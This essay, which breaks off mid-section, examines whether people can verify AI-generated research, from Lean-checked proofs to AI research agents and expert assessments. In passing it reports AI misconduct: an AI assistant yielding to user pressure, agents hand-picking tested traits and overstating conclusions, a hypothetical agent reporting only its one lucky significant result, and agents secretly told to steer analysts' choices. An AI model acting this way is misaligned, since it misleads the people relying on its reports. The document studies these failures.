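The larger part of Lean translates what a person or an AI system writes, with all its shortcuts, into a long chain of elementary steps. A small part, the kernel, checks that each step follows the rules. If the larger part makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so users mainly have to trust the kernel. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without understanding the business.

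Authors can build on Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean that holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Thomas Hales took up formal proof after referees failed to settle whether his own work was right. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and then said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales and his collaborators finished a formal proof in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work.

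Formalising a proof takes more work than most papers justify, but AI can now do most of it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalise their own results. So AI adds to the number of proofs that need checking, but also makes it much easier to put them in a form that a computer can check.

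### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can establish that a proof is valid for the statement in the file, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. A 2026 Xena blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, shows how easily the formal statement can differ from the intended one.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Suppose somebody writes this in Lean but only requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it but accept a very short proof that it is false. A careless laboratory could then announce that its AI had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem, although the AI had correctly proved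 only that 0 + 0 = 0.

A hard theorem can become trivial to prove if its statement includes a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, it is easy to prove that every even number both below 2 and above 4 is the sum of two primes, because no such numbers exist. A reader would easily notice this mistake in one sentence, but could miss a similar one in several hundred lines of definitions.

Anyone who knows Lean well can spot the mistake in the Fermat example. Some statements are much longer, because Mathlib doesn't yet define everything they mention. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on definitions that take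 up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one definition had described the wrong group, the list would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false.

Reviewers also have to check what a proof assumes. Lean lets authors add axioms, so someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Authors can also leave a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder "sorry". A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem and shows whether its proof relies on "sorry". Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so anything else on the list is a reason to look closer.

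Even running the check can require help from the company whose AI wrote the proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

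### OpenAI's results in August and September

In August OpenAI published ten results by a version of Astra, then its next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper over the following days told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. In its press release, OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Lean can't catch citation faults, because they don't affect whether a proof is valid.

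On September 8 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always keep doing so. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point after a finite time.

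The proof concerns a fluid under an outside force. The official description of the prize problem allows a smooth force in a proof that solutions break down, so a result of this kind can count. The proof doesn't settle whether solutions can break down without an outside force, which many mathematicians would also like to know.

Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, certification in Lean all but guaranteed that the proof was correct. The article also reported an allegation, which OpenAI denied, that the company had drawn on unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

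Five weeks later, seven experts in formalisation, including Avigad and Buzzard, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that they had little doubt the solution was correct but found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Their confidence came from the Lean code. In Information Age (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee was more wary of such code and pointed to past problems with AI-generated formalisations, including the one for Navier–Stokes.

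### 722 papers at once

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The papers claim to settle several well-known questions, including the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a problem about operator algebras from the 1940s.

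The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, according to a Retraction Watch report cited by Mint. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, and Lean would probably have caught the error.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but less had been checked than that figure suggests. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that 290 theorems had code, but that for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. That leaves about 250 theorems whose code does state the main result, whereas Lee had reported OpenAI's claim to have formalised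 300 of the main results. Buzzard had no reason to think the code would fail the remaining tests, but for many of the papers nobody had yet done them.

Papers without usable code need human readers, but the writing discouraged them. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Avigad and colleagues called most of the write-ups impenetrable. When Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, it dismissed the paper as a hallucination. This is weak evidence against the paper, because AI systems can misjudge proofs too.

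How much work would it take to referee everything? Suppose that an expert needs 40 hours for each paper and works 1,800 hours a year. Then 722 papers take

722 × 40 = 28,880 hours,

or about 16 working years. Formalisation would shorten this if an expert only had to confirm that the Lean statement matches the paper. The table assumes that this takes four hours, and that the 250 usable formal statements belong to 250 different papers.

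| What the experts do | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Referee all 722 papers | 28,880 | 16.0 |
| Check 250 formal statements and referee the other 472 papers | 19,880 | 11.0 |
| Check 722 formal statements, if OpenAI had formalised every main result | 2,888 | 1.6 |

The 40 hours assumed for refereeing a paper could be too high, because papers in the same group share arguments, or far too low, because reviewers can take years over a long technical paper. The four hours are optimistic for any statement that needs thousands of lines of new definitions. At 100 lines an hour, reading the 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture would take 100 hours, more than the time assumed for refereeing a whole paper.

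If 722 mathematicians each took one paper, they could finish the sixteen years of work in a week. But each paper needs a specialist, who would have to put aside her own research to read a badly written argument that took OpenAI a few hours of computing to produce. Mathematicians might do this once for a set of famous problems, but they are less likely to do it every month.

### Advice without enforcement

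OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has hosted since September. Its members reportedly include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, all Fields medalists. In late September the group recommended that AI laboratories publish mathematical results promptly, through academic channels where possible, and disclose the model, the prompts and the computing costs. It also asked them to stop using such results to market their models.

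OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published estimates of computing costs, summaries of some of the model's reasoning, and statistics on the problems it had attempted. It did not publish the prompts or name the model. The group said that the papers included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but International Business Times reports that it did not endorse them. The group can tell laboratories what mathematicians need to check a result, but it does not referee the papers. Its influence depends on how much the companies value mathematicians' goodwill.

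In late October OpenAI tried giving results to experts who would explain them. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three arrangements. OpenAI simply published a proof of a conjecture about waves. It also published a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science, but asked an outside group to examine and explain it. A group of physicists received results on quantum field theory and could decide when to release them. Each group would get academic credit for its own explanations.

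The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles in which a solver has to make *n* yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but the hypothesis says that even the best method needs a time that grows at least as fast as

2^(cn)

for some fixed number *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, for example, every ten extra choices would double the time. Most computer scientists believe the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers use it to argue that no fast method exists for some other problem. If it is false, those theorems remain correct but no longer show that the other problems are hard.

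The group OpenAI asked to examine this result includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, who are well placed to find a mistake and have a strong reason to look for one. They can also work out which of the hundreds of papers the refutation makes pointless, which a formal proof of it wouldn't show. But when the refutation was announced, it was still OpenAI's claim, and the physics group had not yet published anything.

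### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*), a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. It says that

if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released what he says is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean,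 but no proof that people could read.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four tests that Buzzard had published the week before.

| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
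| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib and found an exact match |
| Could it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof file |

The first answer depends mostly on work that people did in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had an AI-written proof of it. The statement is one line long, so specialists could agree on it without reading any of Alpöge's code. Agreeing would have been much harder if Claude had also written thousands of lines of definitions.

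*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is a log of the checks that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran on the first day. He found that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another took just over three. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent made by the company whose proof he was checking. People don't have to take his word for the result, though, because anyone whose computer has enough memory could download the proof and repeat the checks.

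The variety of checkers mattered because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had reported a bug that let Lean accept a false proof. The bug affected versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the files. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another written in a different language. These kernels come much closer to Goldman's independent second expert than several copies of one AI model do. Two of the checkers also have a formal guarantee, assuming set theory, that they will never accept an invalid proof.

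James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the result was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Twelve referees took four years to become that confident about Hales's proof. The hypothesis also implies one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8, so that claim is true whether or not OpenAI's own proof works.

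The proof's length turned out to be a poor measure of its difficulty. Alpöge had said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but on November 23 he admitted that this was a joke. Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the one meant for readers has about 300,000 lines and the other about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one on November 26 and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

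The short version has 76,000 lines of code, down from about 15 million in the original. Counting comments and blank lines too, it has 113,000, down from 17.4 million. The reduction is more than 99% either way. Headlines compared 76,000 with 17.4 million, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* explains that only the larger figure includes comments and blank lines.

It also makes outside checking easier. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but the new version takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Many mathematics departments own similar computers, so they would no longer need the kind of help Buzzard needed from a company with Fermat's Last Theorem.

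The Clay Mathematics Institute has stricter requirements than the Lean community. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass before the institute considers a prize. In late November, there was still no paper to submit.

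### Correct, understood and important

A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it, and a theorem can be correct and well understood but of little interest. Mathematicians used to judge correctness, understanding and interest together, because a referee who worked through a proof usually learned why it worked and whether it might lead to further results. The proof assistant Lean checks only whether the proof is correct.

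People still have to do some work to check that a proof is correct, but much less than before. They have to agree on the statement and its definitions, see which axioms the proof uses, and run checkers they have reason to trust. They don't have to follow the argument, so these checks should still work if AI systems write proofs that no mathematician could have found. The checks work best when people wrote the statement themselves, in advance, and the company releases its code.

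Understanding the Riemann proof will take much longer. At 100 lines of code an hour, one person would need 83 working years to read the 15 million lines of the original. Reading the 76,000-line short version would take about five months, which is feasible, but the people who made it say no mathematician has yet read it through. Even Alpöge wrote in his note that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them might make no sense.

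Rubinstein has begun to write an account that mathematicians can follow, with help from Claude and models from OpenAI and Google. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages and was still incomplete. AI may well become better at explaining proofs, but a reader who finds an explanation clear could have what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of understanding. A better sign that mathematicians understand a proof is that they can use its ideas to solve other problems. According to Avigad and colleagues, mathematicians have already done this with a few AI results, including OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and an earlier result by Anthropic on the zeros of the zeta function.

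A formal proof that nobody understands can also be hard to use. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, it overtook a team already working on it. The team tried to tidy up the company's code, then decided it was easier to discard it and redo the work properly, still with AI's help. Avigad and colleagues worry that a rush to formalise everything would produce libraries that nobody uses and discourage good research.

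Importance is the hardest of the three to hand over to a machine. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was a feat of programming, but mathematicians had accepted the theorem for decades. Buzzard told The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. The Riemann Hypothesis matters much more because many other theorems depend on it, but part of its value still depends on understanding the proof. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, said that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that are so far only partly connected.

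An AI system could probably predict which theorems mathematicians will cite. Deciding which questions deserve their time is more like Rudner's problem of how much evidence is enough, because it depends on what people want from the subject. For the October papers, OpenAI made much of that decision when it gave its model some 4,000 problems and picked which answers to publish, and checking the proofs in Lean would not have changed either choice.

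## Whether scientists can check AI-driven research outside mathematics

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, so a biologist has to judge whether the data, the method and the reasoning support a conclusion. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) draws the line at whether a computer can hold the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive check. If a study depends on an experiment or observation, part of the evidence lies outside the computer, and readers usually see only what the researchers chose to write down.

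### What a paper can leave out

Suppose an AI agent tests a useless drug against 20 unrelated outcomes, each of which has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If an AI agent tests 50 independent outcomes at the 5% significance level and there is no real effect on any of them, there is a 92% chance that at least one will appear significant. If the agent reports only that outcome, the paper's conclusion can be worthless even if every number in it is correct. Human researchers can do this too, and even honest analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. But an agent can run hundreds of analyses in the time a person takes to run a few.

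Physical experiments don't remove the problem, because somebody has to interpret the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether A-Lab had correctly identified what it made.

Repeating an experiment would expose many such faults, but it is slow. One project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers in cancer biology. When it ended in 2021, after eight years, the researchers had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the original papers described an experiment fully enough to repeat without asking the authors for more information.

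AI systems could do better here because they can record every step they take, but few developers publish the records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate research, most of them in AI itself. The developers of 20 had released code, but only nine had released the random seeds or run logs needed to reproduce a result, and only nine reported any check that a finding was new.

A person who approves a paper from a system without such records can still catch some errors. She can look up the references, and she may notice that the paper compares its new method with a weak alternative. But she can't see whether the agent got its result in only one of 30 attempts. The figure for novelty checks is rough, because a second person classifying the systems agreed less often on that point. Ding and colleagues also counted what a reviewer could inspect, not which errors reviewers caught.

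### Reviewers who had done the work themselves

The best-prepared reviewer is probably someone who has already spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found such reviewers by taking questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyses tables have changed in character. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for computing. Its task was to write a paper good enough for the conference, which researchers who had written the original paper then graded.

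The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts.

The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". In the persona study, the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it tested. It had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

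AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of these faults. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance. But it listed serious objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The assistant never had a good paper to judge, so it may just reject everything. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts.

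Kirgis and colleagues then gave the question about tables to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It improved on the first agent by finding data that had changed in the real world, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small and its paper contributed nothing new, so these failures were not limited to one company's model.

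Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had an interest in the outcome. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They were also co-authors of the study, whose leaders include Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The researchers disclosed all this and published the reviews and as many of the logs as they could. Independent experts who didn't know which papers came from an AI would be less open to bias but would know less about the questions.

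The graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5, so they found these papers easy to reject. A competent paper with a false conclusion would have been a harder test, but neither agent produced one. This kind of review also takes days of work by people who already know the question well, so very few AI-written papers could receive it.

### When no experiment can settle the question

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "verification-poor" for problems that no repeatable test can settle. Its example is the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. Observations, traces of past climates and computer models give conflicting evidence about it. Scientists can't run repeated experiments on the circulation itself, so they have to weigh the evidence together and agree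 on what it supports.

In November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists wrote an assessment of the question with an assistant built on Google's Gemini. The assistant began with a 798-word outline, which the scientists expanded to 2,107 words. It then turned the expanded outline into six draft sections with references, which the scientists revised in small groups.

| Section | AI draft: words (references) | Experts' version: words (references) | Hours logged |
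|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 501 (5) | 526 (6) | 0.5 |
| Physical basis | 410 (3) | 1,400 (14) | 3.5 |
| Evidence for variability and slowdown | 675 (7) | 2,376 (31) | 14.8 |
| Debate over tipping points | 606 (3) | 1,662 (13) | 4.5 |
| Impacts and risks | 785 (7) | 1,345 (13) | 9.8 |
| Conclusion | 498 (7) | 960 (18) | 0.8 |

The scientists kept most of what the AI had written, but they contributed 58% of the final report. They barely lengthened the introduction but expanded the section on whether the circulation is slowing to three and a half times its original length. They also had to watch for the AI's mistakes. It had trouble combining figures from different studies, missed caveats, mixed up reference numbers and sometimes gave in when a user pressed it.

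The scientists logged 46 hours and 33 minutes in total, about three and a half hours each. The participants estimated that similar work usually takes 100 to 200 hours, which would mean the assistant made the work two to four times faster. But 38% of those surveyed put the speed-up at seven times or more, which would mean at least 325 hours of ordinary work, so these estimates are rough. The logged time also excludes reading that people did outside the tool, and no comparable group wrote the report without AI.

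The 13 scientists co-authored the study with the Google DeepMind researchers who tested the assistant with them. The scientists judged the report ready for peer review, but outside reviewers might find errors that they missed. The case shows that experts with time and relevant knowledge can greatly improve an AI draft. Nobody had a list of the draft's errors, so the share that the scientists caught is unknown.

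### A dispute over who found an enzyme system

Experts also check whether a result is new. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents searched 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Similar repeats led biologists to CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

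Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing covering them. He said his group had identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude for much of it and shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, confirmed that he and others had known about Mestre's work for years.

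Some of the finding was already public. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that a 2021 paper on one of the viruses had identified the enzyme and proposed that an RNA molecule accompanied it. That paper didn't describe the repeats or a partner gene beside them, so these were Anthropic's contribution. Mestre says his group had found them too.

Specialists could quickly say what was already known because they had worked on it, but they have a much harder time establishing how Claude found the system. Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained Claude on his conversations with it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists couldn't see them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre accepts that he can't show the company took his work. He now thinks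 it likelier that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five example enzymes but did not describe the exact prompts they used.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude could have spotted the repeats unaided. Infobae reports that the company showed the DNA to seven of its models, and that the four most capable identified the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. This makes Claude's part in the discovery plausible, but it doesn't show how much people steered the search beforehand. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside another family of enzymes, so two groups could plausibly find such a pattern independently.

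The answer affects the strength of the evidence as well as who gets credit. If Claude worked without Mestre's research, two groups have found the same repeats independently, which is good evidence that the pattern is real. If his drafts did reach the model, Claude's report adds much less, for the same reason that Goldman gave no weight to an expert who merely follows another. Outsiders would need access to Anthropic's training data and full records to tell which happened. Mestre has since begun moving his projects to other companies' models.

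### More papers than reviewers can handle

Mestre noticed a claim that was in the news and happened to concern his own subject, but most papers get only ordinary peer review. Peer reviewers missed most of the errors in Schroter's test, and they often disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Both figures can be true because the conference rejects most submissions. It also instructs its reviewers to examine the main arguments, not to verify every line.

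Automated research could add many papers to this system. In February 2026, a system called FARS started running nonstop and wrote more than 166 papers in a little over 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. Anyone who builds on those papers without checking them takes on what Celik and Al-Hashimi call verification debt.

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built a set of charts to help people decide which of these papers to read. Of the first 103, about 76% had scores that the charts label acceptable. These scores are weak evidence of quality because they came from PaperReview.ai, the website of the Stanford tool that recommended accepting early drafts in the Kirgis study. Low-scoring papers more often had poor comparisons, thin statistics or missing references. Readers can see these faults in the papers themselves, but the charts offer little help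 with results that an agent discarded without reporting them.

The number of papers outside computer science on the preprint server arXiv grew by about 8% a year between January 2022 and November 2025. That was no faster than it had grown for decades, even though chatbots had become common by then. Growth sped up only after November 2025, when AI agents able to carry out much of a study were spreading. The timing suggests that agents contributed to the faster growth, but doesn't prove it.

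Reviewers also report less confidence in their judgements. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, collected 73,089 reviews from 45 computer science venues. Between 2017 and 2025, reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 5, both at AI venues and at others. Lu and colleagues suggest that a large number of newcomers have become reviewers and that organisers struggle to match papers with people who know the subject. Their data fit that explanation but don't test it. Reviewers may also have started to rate the same level of knowledge more modestly.

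### A narrower range of research

Two studies of published papers bear on Messeri and Crockett's fear that AI will draw science towards a few methods and questions.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues compared research with and without AI across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% smaller.

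Productive and well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so the comparison doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. The narrowing may also reflect who adopts AI, because it works best on questions with plenty of data, and scientists who already study those questions have more reason to use it. The dataset covers decades of machine learning, and most of its papers predate agents that can run a study.

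Lu and colleagues, including James Evans, who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, studied only computer science. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million abstracts and calculated how unevenly attention was spread among the keywords each year. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a single keyword gets it all. It barely changed from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. The rise began the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

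Researchers also moved into AI. Lu and colleagues sorted authors into AI, systems and theory, and found that AI gained more people than it lost in every year of the study. AI was also the destination for 54% of the 918,862 moves between these groups, but this is less telling because there were only three groups and AI already accounted for 40% of papers in 2017.

Lu and colleagues also tried to measure whether the field is running out of ideas. They counted each noun that appeared in at least ten abstracts two years running as an idea. They found that every breakthrough brought a burst of new nouns and then a decline, and that the declines became steeper. But nouns are a poor measure of ideas, since researchers can describe a new method in old words or give an old method a fashionable name. Investment and computing power grew over the same years, so the study can't show that the Transformer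 caused the narrowing. Lu and colleagues accept that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a firm conclusion about language models.

A common remedy for overloaded reviewers might make the narrowing worse. Several AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated such a rule with 100 scientists, of whom five submitted about 20 papers per round and the rest about two. A scientist who submitted *k* papers was chosen as a reviewer in proportion to

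1 + ρk,

where ρ sets the strength of the rule. Without the rule, ρ is 0 and the five prolific scientists do 5% of the reviewing. When ρ is 3, each of them has a weight of 61 against 7 for everyone else, so together they do about 31%. That is close to their share of the submissions, which is why the rule looks fair. But the simulated reviewers prefer work like their own, so accepted papers cluster around the tastes of a few people. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand and present the result only as proof that the rule could have this effect. To find out whether it does, conferences could apply the rule to a random half of their submissions and compare what each half accepts.

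## Whether experts judge independently when they work with AI

The climate scientists who assessed the Atlantic currents began with an AI-written outline. They changed much of the draft that followed, but nobody knows whether they would have reached the same conclusions from an outline that leaned the other way. Researchers could test this by giving similar experts AI systems with different opinions and seeing whether the experts then disagree too. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports such an experiment.

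### A coin flip in the agent's instructions

The participants were 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, or working out from data whether one thing causes another. Each used Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped a fictional cooperative's farms, then recommended whether to extend or end the programme.

The analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. If the advisers had persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, the programme might look good on the first measure and wasteful on the second.

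A separate coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice and on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to back down if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know this, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of them suspected it. An analyst who agrees with an ordinary agent might have reached the same view alone. The coin flips make it possible to separate the agent's influence from the analysts' own views, which could not depend on flips they never saw.

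Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) describes the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate of agreement on each choice.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost, or yield per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or every farm equally | 90% |
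| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in levels, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members of the cooperative, or only those enrolled | 81% |

### What 86% agreement means

The average across the four choices was 86%, but agents with no influence at all would have scored about 50%. To see how much the agents changed, let *a* be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when it favours B. With a fair coin, the rate of agreement is

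[a + (1 − b)] / 2 = 0.86, so a − b = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

If the agent is equally persuasive in both directions, 86% of analysts choose A when it favours A, and 14% choose A when it favours B. If A is more popular to begin with, the figures might be 96% and 24%, but the gap is still 72 points, the same gap that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. If nobody chose an option merely to oppose the agent, the agent determined about 72% of the choices. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way without it, and half of those happened to match the agent's side.

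An analyst who follows the agent 86% of the time, with each choice independent of the others, follows it on all four with probability

0.86⁴ ≈ 55%.

Without any influence, the chance of an analyst matching the agent on all four choices would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The choices may not be independent, though, because someone who trusts the agent on one is likely to trust it on the next. Based on the four rates alone, anywhere from 45% to 81% of analysts could have followed the agent every time. The lower figure applies if each analyst who departed from the agent did so only once (100 − 8 − 10 − 18 − 19 = 45). The upper figure is the lowest rate in the table.

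### Persuaded, or just going along

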